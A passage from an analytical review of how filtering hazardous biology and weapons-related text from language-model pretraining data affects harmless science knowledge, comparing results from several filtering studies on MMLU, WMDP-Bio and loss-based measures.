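| A certain dairy bacterium resists one such virus | 5 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 → 1 | 10% → 2% |

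The antibiotics fact loses 510 documents, far more than the other two together, but the model still recalls it. The cheese fact loses only 43, but the model's recall of it becomes much less reliable because the fact is fairly rare and most of its mentions are in the kind of text the filter removes. The fact about the dairy bacterium loses an even larger share of its documents, but the model could hardly recall it before filtering.

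A *random-removal control*, a model trained after deleting the same amount of text at random, would separate these two causes. If the filter removed 5% of the whole corpus, random removal would leave about 62 of the 65 documents on cheese, and the chance of recall would fall only from 70% to 69%.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar but much flatter curve in existing models. They asked 16 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. Quality rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and the number of academic works on the topic. By their fitted formula, a topic with a tenth as many works scores 39% instead of 50%, 85% instead of 90%, or 3% instead of 5%, so scores again change most in the middle of the curve. They could not vary the training data, so their results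 show differences between topics and don't measure the effect of removing text. The curve may be flatter because the models could choose which references to give and would probably choose ones they knew well.

MMLU's biology questions probably resemble the antibiotics fact more than the cheese fact, because students preparing for exams mostly learn what textbooks, course notes and revision websites repeat. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) provide some direct evidence in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the open web covers such questions. They searched web text for keywords from MMLU questions and had a language model judge the results. For college biology, the search returned about 27 documents per question, of which an average of 2.7 supported the correct answer and 0.2 contradicted it. This does not show how often each fact occurs in a full training corpus, or how many supporting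 documents a biology filter would remove. But if exam facts are as widespread as this suggests, even a separate biology score will understate the loss of specialised knowledge.

### Whether larger models relearn the missing material

The main reason to expect less collateral loss in practice is that large models need fewer examples to learn a subject. Rathi and Radford argue that a strict filter removes nearly all text on the filtered topic but leaves some of the harmless text around it. A sufficiently large model could then learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but would have almost no text from which to learn the filtered topic.

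Rathi and Radford tested this by varying the classifier's threshold so that it filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. In the first version, using models with 521 million parameters, stricter thresholds raised the loss on biology articles along with the loss on medical text. Filtering single tokens gave a lower biology loss than filtering whole documents at the same medical loss. In the second version, they trained models of several sizes up to 521 million parameters with token-level loss masking. Once the models were large enough, the stricter filters came closer to the desired combination of high medical loss and low non-medical loss. They also report that more aggressive filters "decrease performance across the board".

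The experiment supports the first half of the argument, that a strict filter can separate the two kinds of knowledge better as models grow. It does not show that the loss of harmless knowledge disappears. The largest model in the sweep was small by current standards, and Rathi and Radford's argument assumes a developer who can increase scale indefinitely. The general decline is also hard to attribute, because a model that ignores half of its tokens learns from much less text on every subject. Only a control that removes tokens at random would show how much of the decline came from the choice of topic.

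If a model ten times larger needs one-fourteenth as many exposures, as the exponent measured by Gu and colleagues suggests, filtering would affect its recall of the invented facts differently. Its chance of recalling the cheese fact would fall only from 98% to 94%, a loss of 4 points compared with 31 for the small model. But its chance of recalling the fact about the dairy bacterium would fall from 73% to 28%, a loss of 45 points compared with 8. On these assumptions, greater scale moves the collateral loss towards rarer knowledge rather than removing it, and exams for students are less likely to test that knowledge.

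Smith and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The real papers cited by Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion. Larger models cited more obscure papers, so they also had more obscure knowledge to lose. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size they tested, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 academic works.

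Adding more ordinary web text may not replace what a filter removed. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training corpora and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A developer who tries to fill the gap with another web crawl is therefore likely to get many more pages on antibiotics but few on viruses in cheese.

### Text discarded as low quality

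Mohri and colleagues studied a different kind of filter, one that developers use to remove badly written, repetitive or otherwise unpromising web pages. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, with as many passes over the data as were useful. Most of the filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. Large models even benefited from additional documents with their words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

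Unfiltered text is better only when training uses a lot of computation. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

These numbers do not apply to topic filters. A quality filter selects mainly by language and style, so when it discards a poor page about vaccines, better pages with the same facts usually remain, whereas a topic filter discards both. Mohri and colleagues also measured loss on general and educational text, where a deficit in one branch of biology would hardly show.

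The result still bears on topic filters. It means a developer cannot assume that harmless text removed by mistake was worthless just because much of it was poorly written. Mohri and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of when a filter does harm, in which training examples vote on the answer to a question, each weighted by its similarity to the question. A filter helps if it removes more of the wrong votes than of the right ones. If it removes nearly all the similar examples, the right answer loses its support and the prediction gets worse. A quality filter does this only in extreme cases, but a topic filter normally does it to harmless questions whose closest examples are about the filtered topic.

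Mohri and colleagues' finding suggests that large models gain more from discarded text, while Rathi and Radford's argument suggests that they miss it less. Both can be true because a larger model learns more from the text that remains but would also have learned more from the text that the filter removed. Whether the gap narrows as models grow depends on how rare the knowledge is.

### Predictions for text at different distances

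Lu and Zhang derived a formula that turns these steps into a rough prediction for loss. They used it for low-precision arithmetic, which makes each exposure to a fact less effective, but removing a share q of a subject's text has much the same effect. It sets the model back by

δ = log₂[1 / (1 − q)]

doublings of exposure, so that removing half of the text costs one doubling. The rise in loss is then about δ times the amount by which one more doubling would have lowered the loss on that subject. The strict filter from the invented corpus of 10,000 documents gives the following values, if other text replaces what it removed in proportion.

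| Text | Share removed | Doublings of exposure lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered topic | 98% | 5.6 | Much higher |
| Near domain | 29% | 0.46 | Slightly higher |
| Far domain | 0.02% | −0.04 | Unchanged or slightly lower |

Loss should therefore rise steeply towards the filtered topic. A stricter threshold should extend this rise further into the near domain, and a token-level filter should limit it. A control model trained with text removed at random should show about the same change at every distance from the topic. If the filtered model shows the same pattern, the cause is the amount of text removed rather than its topic.

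The formula leaves out what a model learns about one subject from text on another. Near-domain loss will rise by more than the share of removed biology text implies if papers on dangerous viruses also contain general cell biology, and by less if the remaining chemistry and medicine text covers some of the same ideas.

Average loss should also understate the damage to rare facts, because common facts appear in more of the text. In Lu and Zhang's experiment on biographies alone, the most frequently mentioned ninth of people accounted for half of the tokens that state facts. A model trained in low precision needed 1.3 times as many exposures to recall the same facts, which is like losing a quarter of the relevant documents, yet its average loss was only about 0.5% higher. Loss on biology articles could therefore rise only slightly even if the model no longer knew many specialised facts. Within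 the near domain, performance should fall most on questions that the unfiltered model answers correctly but not easily, and whose answers appear mostly in text similar to that on the filtered topic. In larger models, those questions should be about rarer facts.

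## Language models compared on exam questions after filtering

Two studies from August 2025 tested filtered models on general benchmarks and on exam questions about harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on biology that could bear on weapons, and their science questions covered general biology. Chen and colleagues filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their science questions covered biology and chemistry together. The evidence that filtering did little damage is much stronger for general ability than for harmless science, which they tested with only a few hundred questions.

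### General scores in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of English web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture. Half of the mixture was web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and instructions with answers. They made it rich in science so that the unfiltered model would score high enough on a test of hazardous biology for filtering to lower the score. They stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on that test, and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments.

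Their strong filter used only the list of suspect terms in both phases, and removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the last. Their weak filter differed only in the last phase, where it removed about half as many documents because the classifier also had to flag a document before it was removed.

The team used three general tests besides MMLU. PIQA has questions about everyday physical tasks, HellaSwag has questions about how everyday scenes are likely to continue, and LAMBADA requires the model to supply the last word of a passage. The page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model the team released, has a score table that also covers other filter combinations. Changes from the unfiltered model are in brackets.

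| Main phase | Last phase | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
| Terms only | Terms only (strong filter) | 43.2 (−1.7) | 47.3 (+0.2) | 55.5 (−0.5) |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier (weak filter) | 44.8 (−0.1) | 54.1 (+7.0) | 57.9 (+1.8) |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 43.9 (−1.0) | 51.8 (+4.7) | 57.4 (+1.3) |
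| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 43.2 (−1.8) | 48.9 (+1.8) | 56.2 (+0.2) |
| Terms and lenient classifier | Terms and lenient classifier | 44.1 (−0.8) | 46.9 (−0.2) | 55.8 (−0.2) |

The average of the four tests is misleading here. With filtering by terms and classifier in both training phases, MMLU fell by 1.0 points but the average rose by 1.3, mainly because LAMBADA rose by 4.7. LAMBADA is a poor guide to a filter's effect, because the unfiltered model's score on it dropped from 63% to 47% during the last phase of training.

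O'Brien and colleagues say in their blog post on the study that the strong filter leads to "slight regressions in MMLU". The score fell by 1.71 points, or about 240 questions. This is more than the minimum detectable loss of 1.1 points for the full MMLU, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

Variation between training runs might explain a gap of 1.7 points. If runs differ as much as the ten that Madaan and colleagues compared, which had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, two models trained on the same data would end up at least 1.7 points apart about one time in 30. The spread here may well be larger, because a milder filter should not do more damage than a stricter one, yet before the last phase the model trained with the milder filter scored 1.8 points below the unfiltered model, while the one trained with the strong filter scored 0.7 points above it. All five filtered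 models in the table finished below the unfiltered model, but there was only one unfiltered model, and a lucky run for it could explain all five differences.

The measured gap also depends on the details of testing. In another experiment in the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues report scores of 45.7% for the unfiltered model and 44.7% for the weakly filtered one, a gap of 1.0 points instead of 0.1.

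If the fall of 240 correct answers is real, lost biology knowledge cannot explain all of it. MMLU has 720 questions on biology, virology and medical genetics. A model whose accuracy on these fell from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing would answer 144 fewer correctly. The other 96 or so would have to come from the remaining 53 subjects. O'Brien and colleagues use these subjects for their general score because they consider them "substantially disjoint" from the filtered data, but 845 of the questions, about 6% of the total, cover anatomy, clinical knowledge and medicine. A 10-point loss on those questions would lower the general score by only 0.6 points.

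### The score in harmless biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology, which they describe as knowledge "that is desirable to keep in the model", with the 454 questions on high-school and college biology. They show the results only as bars in a chart, without numbers, on an axis marked every 10 points. A reader can rule out a collapse in biology scores from this chart, but cannot tell whether the filter lowered them by a point or two or not at all. In the caption they call the effects on general capabilities minor, and in the text they report no apparent net degradation of "non-bio capabilities", which excludes biology.

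The test is too small to settle the matter, even with exact numbers. With 454 questions, the minimum detectable loss is 5.9 points. If the unfiltered model scored 50%, which is 25 points better than guessing, the strong filter could have removed nearly a quarter of the biology knowledge the test measures before the study could reliably detect the loss. A true loss of 3 points would have produced a significant result only about 30% of the time.

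O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both the general score and the biology score because these subjects overlap with the hazard test. This is reasonable for judging whether the filter works, since a lower virology score could be either a success or a harm. But it means that no separate score measures harmless knowledge on the 266 MMLU questions closest to the filtered topic, where one would expect the largest collateral loss.

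### The hazard test and its shortcuts

The hazard test, WMDP-Bio, provides some evidence about the harmless knowledge closest to what the filter is meant to remove. It has 1,273 four-option questions written by experts. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge related to biological weapons. For example, one asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is useful to know in gene therapy. A lower score on such questions counts as a success for the filter, but it also partly reflects a loss of useful knowledge.

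O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on the test gets 46% of questions right, almost twice the rate of random guessing. A model can do fairly well this way without knowing much biology, so they made two repaired versions of the test.

For the first, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right answer for 405 questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed at random. The training data for one of them, Llama 3.3, ended before the test came out, so its score is unlikely to come from memorised answers. They removed the 405 questions, which left 868.

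The second version uses the cloze format, so the options never appear together in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

| WMDP-Bio questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
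| The 868 without them | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze format (1,076) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the questions with shortcuts and by 9 on the others, so the shortcuts did not hide its effect. Spotting a plausible answer may itself require some familiarity with the subject. Each drop is roughly half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on those questions.

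In the cloze format, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing, so the filter appears to have removed nearly everything the model knew, rather than the half implied by its multiple-choice scores. Seeing the answer options probably helps a model that half remembers an answer or can eliminate the wrong ones. The biology scores in *Deep Ignorance* come from the ordinary multiple-choice format, so if the two formats differ as much for harmless biology, the chart understates the loss there too.

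O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered model scored lower only because it was less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 exam-style documents from MMLU's training set, after removing any that contained suspect terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed close to 10 points, so the filtered model did know less.

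A much lighter filter achieved a large part of this effect. According to EleutherAI's table, the lenient classifier lowered the score on the questions without shortcuts by 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 for the strong filter. The lenient classifier removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase, while the strong filter removed about nine times as many. Many of those extra documents were probably harmless biology, so the last few points of reduction on the hazard test may cause the most collateral loss per point.

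### Answers with the text in front of the model

Filtering could damage both a model's memory for facts and its ability to understand biology. To test the two separately, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered topic. In the closed-book version, the model being tested sees only the question. In the open-book version, it also sees the abstract that contains the answer.

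Without the abstract, the filtered model scored close to chance. With the abstract, it scored close to the unfiltered model, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a gap remained. They suggest that the best answers combine knowledge from training with information in the supplied text. The filtered model can evidently still interpret technical biology text and find an answer in it, which fits their hypothesis that filtering mainly removes precise knowledge.

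It is less clear how much understanding these questions require. The paper describes them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but Claude was instructed to write challenging questions that need solid background knowledge. If most of them only require finding the right sentence, the model could answer them with a weak grasp of the subject. The result is also only partly reassuring for biology students. A filtered model may be able to explain a textbook page they supply, but many students ask a model because they do not have the right page.

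When O'Brien and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, its limitations section no longer included their warning about effects beyond standard benchmarks. In the blog post, they said they came to believe that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering" because removing about 10% of the data had little effect on most benchmarks. That may be true of general ability, but results on benchmarks with so few questions near the filtered topic are weak evidence that a filter did not remove too much.

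### Anthropic's study and its 33% fall

Chen and colleagues trained models at what they call a medium size and measured hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP, the larger test that includes WMDP-Bio. Filtering at their chosen threshold lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Their post's summary describes this as a 33% fall, although the scores differ by only 2.9 percentage points.

The larger figure comes from the correction for chance. Guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

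chance-corrected score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost one third of the margin. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, these scores imply that the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in 100 and the filtered model about 8. Both descriptions are correct, but the 33% loss can suggest that the unfiltered model had a lot of dangerous knowledge.

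Dividing by a small margin also magnifies the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 33% fall runs from about 22% to 44%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because a test would need about 14,000 questions, several times as many as WMDP has, for the choice of questions alone to give a standard error as small as 0.4 points. The 0.4 presumably covers a narrower kind of variation, such as differences between repeated measurements on the same questions.

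For prose and computer code, they used a different scale, based on perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

A 5% rise in perplexity, or a rise of about 0.05 in loss, gives a score of 0.95. On an exam, a score of 0.95 means the model lost 5% of its margin over guessing. Both scores equal 1 when nothing changes, but equal scores below 1 do not mean equal damage.

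Chen and colleagues chose chemistry and biology questions from MMLU as their near-domain test because they expected an overly aggressive filter to damage these subjects first. When they compared filters and thresholds, they found, as they expected, that filtering too aggressively mainly reduced performance in natural science. This is the clearest sign in either study of collateral loss in the near domain. With a more moderate threshold, they saw no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless capabilities: natural science, MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and code.

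### Tests that also helped to choose the filter

A test gives an unbiased estimate of collateral loss only if it was not used to design the filter. Chen and colleagues used MMLU's science questions at two earlier stages.

The researchers checked their classifiers on harmless and harmful documents generated by models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, and a version of the model trained only to be helpful produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. A classifier that did well on this check was good at keeping text that resembles answers to MMLU questions. It might be less good at keeping other harmless science, such as lab manuals or food-safety guides, and the MMLU score would not show the difference.

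This check probably had little influence on the final choice. The best classifier on the generated documents scored 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but it took too much compute to run on the whole corpus. When Chen and colleagues used it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the filtered model did slightly better on hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the generated documents. They therefore used only the smaller classifier, which had scored 0.94.

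A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues compared three filters at several thresholds on the same science questions they then used to report the chosen filter's result. Each measured score includes some luck, so choosing a good score tends to select good luck too. If ten filters all had the same true effect, the best-scoring one would look about 1.5 standard errors better than it was. That is about 2.5 points on the 757 questions in MMLU's high-school and college biology and chemistry tests. The bias in this study is probably smaller, because they also considered the hazard score, and neighbouring thresholds remove much of the same text. Still, new science questions would have given a fairer estimate.

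*Deep Ignorance* has a similar problem, mostly in its hazard test. Its list of suspect terms comes from papers that include the sources of the WMDP-Bio questions, so the filter may remove the tested facts more thoroughly than equally hazardous facts from elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their classifier with texts on other MMLU subjects, such as physics and law, as examples of harmless material. This is a sensible way to avoid mistakes, but it gives MMLU subjects some protection that other harmless subjects may not get. They did little tuning of the classifier, to avoid fitting it too closely to their tests.

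### Losses that the studies could have missed

The following table assumes that the two models in each comparison disagree on 20% of questions. It leaves out variation between training runs, so the true limits are higher. For the Anthropic study, it also assumes that the science test consists of the 757 high-school and college questions.

| Study and test | Questions | Reported change | Minimum detectable loss |
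|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, MMLU, strong filter | 14,042 | −1.7 points | 1.1 points |
| O'Brien and colleagues, MMLU, weak filter | 14,042 | −0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology | 454 | Chart only | 5.9 points |
| O'Brien and colleagues, virology and medical genetics | 266 | No separate score | 7.7 points |
| Chen and colleagues, biology and chemistry | 757 | No significant drop | 4.6 points |

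The result for the weak filter is good evidence against a large general decline, since the upper bound on its loss across all of MMLU is about 0.7 points. But if scores in all other subjects stayed the same, this bound would still allow a 22-point loss in high-school and college biology. The chart makes a loss that large implausible, but not a loss of a few points.

In the Anthropic study, filtering cut the model's margin over guessing on the hazard test by a third. If it had done the same on harmless science, and the unfiltered model scored 35% there, the filtered model would have scored 3.3 points lower, a smaller drop than the science test could reliably detect. The test would have been likely to reveal such damage only if the unfiltered model scored above about 39%. The scores at several thresholds add some evidence beyond this single comparison, but "no significant drop" does not by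 itself establish that the filter spared science more than weapons knowledge.

The scores missing from *Deep Ignorance* would be easy to obtain. EleutherAI released 18 models, with 101 saved versions of each from the main phase of training and 11 from the last. O'Brien and colleagues also published the repaired hazard tests, with the shortcut questions marked. Anyone could run the 720 questions on biology, virology and medical genetics through the filtered and unfiltered models, in both formats, and compare the answers question by question. Pooling all 720 would lower the minimum detectable loss to 4.7 points, and the saved versions would show roughly how much the scores vary by chance during training.

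## Language models compared on text at increasing distance from the filtered topic

The exams were too small to detect a moderate fall in accuracy, so the damage to harmless science remained uncertain. Loss is a more sensitive measure because it changes even when a model's choice of answer does not. In studies that removed medicine or biology from the training data, loss rose clearly in neighbouring subjects but fell slightly or hardly changed in distant ones.

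### Removing medicine and testing biology

Glarou and Jaggi give the clearest numbers. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of four sizes on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For the filtered models, they removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

They used exam questions but measured loss instead of accuracy. They gave the model each question without the answer options and calculated its average loss over the tokens of the correct answer. The medical questions came from three medical question sets and six MMLU subjects, including virology and medical genetics. The near-domain questions were MMLU's 454 on high-school and college biology, and the general questions came from 46 other MMLU subjects. They also measured loss on web pages that the filter would have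 kept, which the table lists as general text. The table gives the change in loss from the unfiltered model of the same size, so a positive number means the filtered model did worse.

| Parameters | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Biology rise ÷ medical rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 0.35 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 0.24 |
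| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 0.29 |
| 1.03 billion | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.35 |

In the largest pair of models, the filtered model typically gives each token of a correct biology answer 36% less probability than the unfiltered model does, compared with 72% less for medical answers and 3% less for general ones. The loss in biology was about a quarter to a third of the loss in medicine, although the filter did not target biology.

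A single average over MMLU would have hidden this. Biology makes up 3.2% of the questions, so a 0.44 rise in loss there adds only 0.014 to the average. The choice of which saved versions of a model to use can change the general result by more than that. Glarou and Jaggi averaged their results over four versions from the end of training, and using only the final one shifts the general result by 0.05 at two of the model sizes.

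Each model had only one pretraining run, so chance could explain part of the difference in any one pair. But biology loss rose in all four pairs, by an average of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.08, while the changes on general questions averaged about zero. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall rise. All four pairs answered the same 454 questions, however, so the rise might be larger or smaller on other biology questions.

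The biology loss does not shrink as the models grow, at least across the sizes tested. Rathi and Radford argue that large models can relearn harmless subjects from the remaining text, which implies that the loss should eventually shrink. These models are too small to settle the question, since the largest has about a billion parameters and trained on roughly 20 billion tokens.

### How much of the removed text was harmless

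Glarou and Jaggi chose the 20% cut to remove nearly all medical documents. On test documents, it removed 99% of the medical ones, but 55% of the documents it removed were not medical (45% precision). If medical and non-medical documents are about equally long, non-medical documents made up 11 of the 20 percentage points removed.

A smaller cut allows a check on this estimate. The documents in the top 5% of tokens had a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%. Both cuts should imply the same share of medical documents in the whole corpus:

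medical share = precision × share removed / recall

20% cut: 0.45 × 20% / 0.99 = 9.1%

5% cut: 0.94 × 5% / 0.51 = 9.2%

The two results agree closely, which supports the assumption about length.

Medical documents also contain non-medical text. In a sample similar to the top 5%, the token labels marked 71% of the text as medical. If that holds for all medical documents, only about 6.4 of the 20 points were medical text, and about two thirds of what the filter removed was non-medical. The non-medical share is probably a little lower, because some of the other documents contain medical passages.

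Much of this harmless text was probably biology. When Glarou and Jaggi labelled documents to train their classifier, they kept veterinary medicine, molecular biology and organismal biology separate from medicine, and pages on these subjects are likely to rank just below the medical ones. A more precise filter would probably do less damage. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, for example, removed less than half as large a share of pretraining documents. The rise of 0.44 is therefore an estimate for an aggressive filter rather than a typical one.

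The 20% cut also limits what the general text can measure. Glarou and Jaggi sorted held-out web pages with the same classifier, counting pages that would fall in the top 5% as medical and pages that would survive the 20% cut as general. Pages between the two thresholds belong to neither group. By the figures above, about 71% of these pages are harmless, and they are the harmless pages most like medicine. The general text therefore excludes the web pages where a loss is most expected, so a change of −0.02 on it is weak evidence about the near domain. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the test and the filter may share blind spots, and they added outside papers and exam questions partly for this reason.

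### Losses expressed as training compute

A rise of 0.4 in loss is hard to judge on its own. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that reducing loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. They and others therefore convert loss into compute. They train unfiltered models with different amounts of compute, fit a curve to their losses on one subject, and read off how much compute an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered model on that subject:

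compute ratio = compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss / compute used for the filtered model

A ratio of 1 means no damage, while a ratio of 0.05 means the filtered model does only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a twentieth of the compute, which is a 20-fold slowdown or a 95% penalty.

Shilov and colleagues removed biology from English Wikipedia and trained models with 254 million parameters on the rest. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned one subject to each article, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these often contain some biology. They trained all models for the same number of steps and averaged the results over three runs.

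| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% penalty | 96% penalty |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% penalty | 67% penalty |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 10% gain | 15% gain |

The weak filter gives the clearer evidence of damage to neighbouring subjects. It kept every article labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment, and with biology gone the model trained on about 4% more of them, but it still became worse at predicting them. Misclassified articles can't explain this, so the model must have learned something about medicine and chemistry from the biology articles.

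A penalty of 7% is small and rather uncertain. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a slight change in loss corresponds to a sizeable percentage change in compute. If loss fell with the 0.1 power of compute, for instance, a 7% penalty at a loss of 3 would mean a rise in loss of only 0.02. The 10% gain on general subjects also looks too large for a model that saw only 4% more text on them. The model may have used capacity it no longer needed for biology, or small errors in the fitted curves may have affected both figures.

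With the strict filter, the penalty on neighbouring subjects comes mostly from removing articles on those subjects. The filter made the model as poor at medicine, chemistry and environment as an unfiltered model with a third of the compute, while the biology penalty rose only from 95% to 96%. On these numbers, extending a filter to neighbouring subjects does a lot of damage for little benefit. Shilov and colleagues caution that loss is only a proxy for what a model can do, and that larger models may learn dangerous material from the few examples a weak filter misses. A developer worried about this might still prefer the strict filter.

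Their alternative to filtering keeps the biology articles but trains only a small, dedicated part of the model on them, then deletes that part. It gave penalties of 99% on biology, 38% on the neighbouring subjects and 5% on general ones. Evidently, methods other than filtering can also cause collateral loss in neighbouring subjects.

### Slowdowns on the filtered topic grow with scale

Rathi and Radford report much larger slowdowns for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold on medical papers, while removing individual tokens caused one of more than 7,000-fold. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

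The 7,000-fold figure is probably rough, because finding an unfiltered model as bad at medicine as the largest token-filtered one seems to require extending the curve well below the smallest model trained. That smallest model has 61 million parameters and used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. Compute for these models grows roughly with the square of their size, since larger models also train on more text.

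Rathi and Radford call biology a canary for closely related abilities and plot the loss on biology papers, but they don't state a slowdown for it. The study's most memorable number measures how well the filter worked on medicine, not how much it weakened related abilities.

The same gap appears in a newer comparison at larger scale. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with and without four specialised collections: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp. Together they contained about 1% as much text as the remaining data. At 800 million parameters, filtering left a compute ratio of 0.99 on the remaining data. In runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the researchers kept virology and removed the other three collections. As model size grew, filtering did more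 damage to performance on the removed subjects, but the damage to performance on the remaining data stayed small.

The ratio of 0.99 is reassuring about general ability, but it comes from an average over web pages, code and scientific papers, which dilutes damage near the filtered topic as an average over MMLU does. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that unwanted capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from useful ones where the two overlap substantially.

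They suggest that the slowdown grows with scale because a small model reduces its loss on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A large model has already learned this, so more of its further improvement comes from knowledge of the subject, which the filtered model can't get elsewhere. Their experiment with children's stories is consistent with this. When they removed all stories on certain themes, a small model still reached a compute ratio of about 0.65 on one of those themes, because it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories.

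If this explanation is right, it should also apply to harmless knowledge that appears mainly in removed documents. Glarou and Jaggi's results are compatible with that. Biology loss rose by about the same amount at every model size, but larger models start from a lower loss, where each further reduction takes more compute. So the same rise usually means a larger slowdown for a larger model.

### Why biology papers can appear to suffer more than medical papers

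One result seems to contradict the expected order. Besides exam questions, Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical papers from PubMed and on abstracts from bioRxiv, a site where authors post biology papers before peer review. At 113 million parameters, filtering alone raised the loss on biology abstracts 1.29 times as much as the loss on medical papers with one training procedure, and 1.41 times as much with another. On exam questions, the corresponding ratio at that size was 0.35.

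The difference probably comes from the type of text, since removing medical text is unlikely to have damaged the model's knowledge of biology more than its knowledge of medicine. A full medical paper includes long passages on statistics, study design and earlier work, which a model can predict without much medical knowledge. It also repeats its technical terms, so the model can copy them from earlier in the paper. An abstract introduces many technical terms in a few sentences and gives the model little to copy. The same loss of knowledge therefore raises the average prediction error more on abstracts than on full papers.

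The larger models provide some support for this. At 1.03 billion parameters, filtering raised the loss on PubMed by 0.21 and the loss on correct medical answers by 1.27, about six times as much. At 521 million parameters, the increases were 0.23 and 1.37, again about six times as much. Exam answers consist largely of words that take medical knowledge to predict, whereas running text contains many words that any fluent model can predict.

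Rathi and Radford reduced this problem by removing medical articles from the non-medical test sets and non-medical articles from the medical set, and then removing individual tokens that did not belong. A rise on one kind of text is still not directly comparable with a rise on another. The compute ratio helps because, for each subject, it compares the filtered model with an unfiltered model's progress on the same text.

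### Token filtering and active suppression

Rathi and Radford tested different thresholds and found that, at the same medical loss, filtering single tokens caused less biology loss than filtering whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi did not find as clear an advantage for token filtering. Their largest models allow a comparison of four methods.

| Method, 1.03 billion parameters | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Biology rise ÷ medical rise |
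|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.35 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.33 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.24 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 0.14 |

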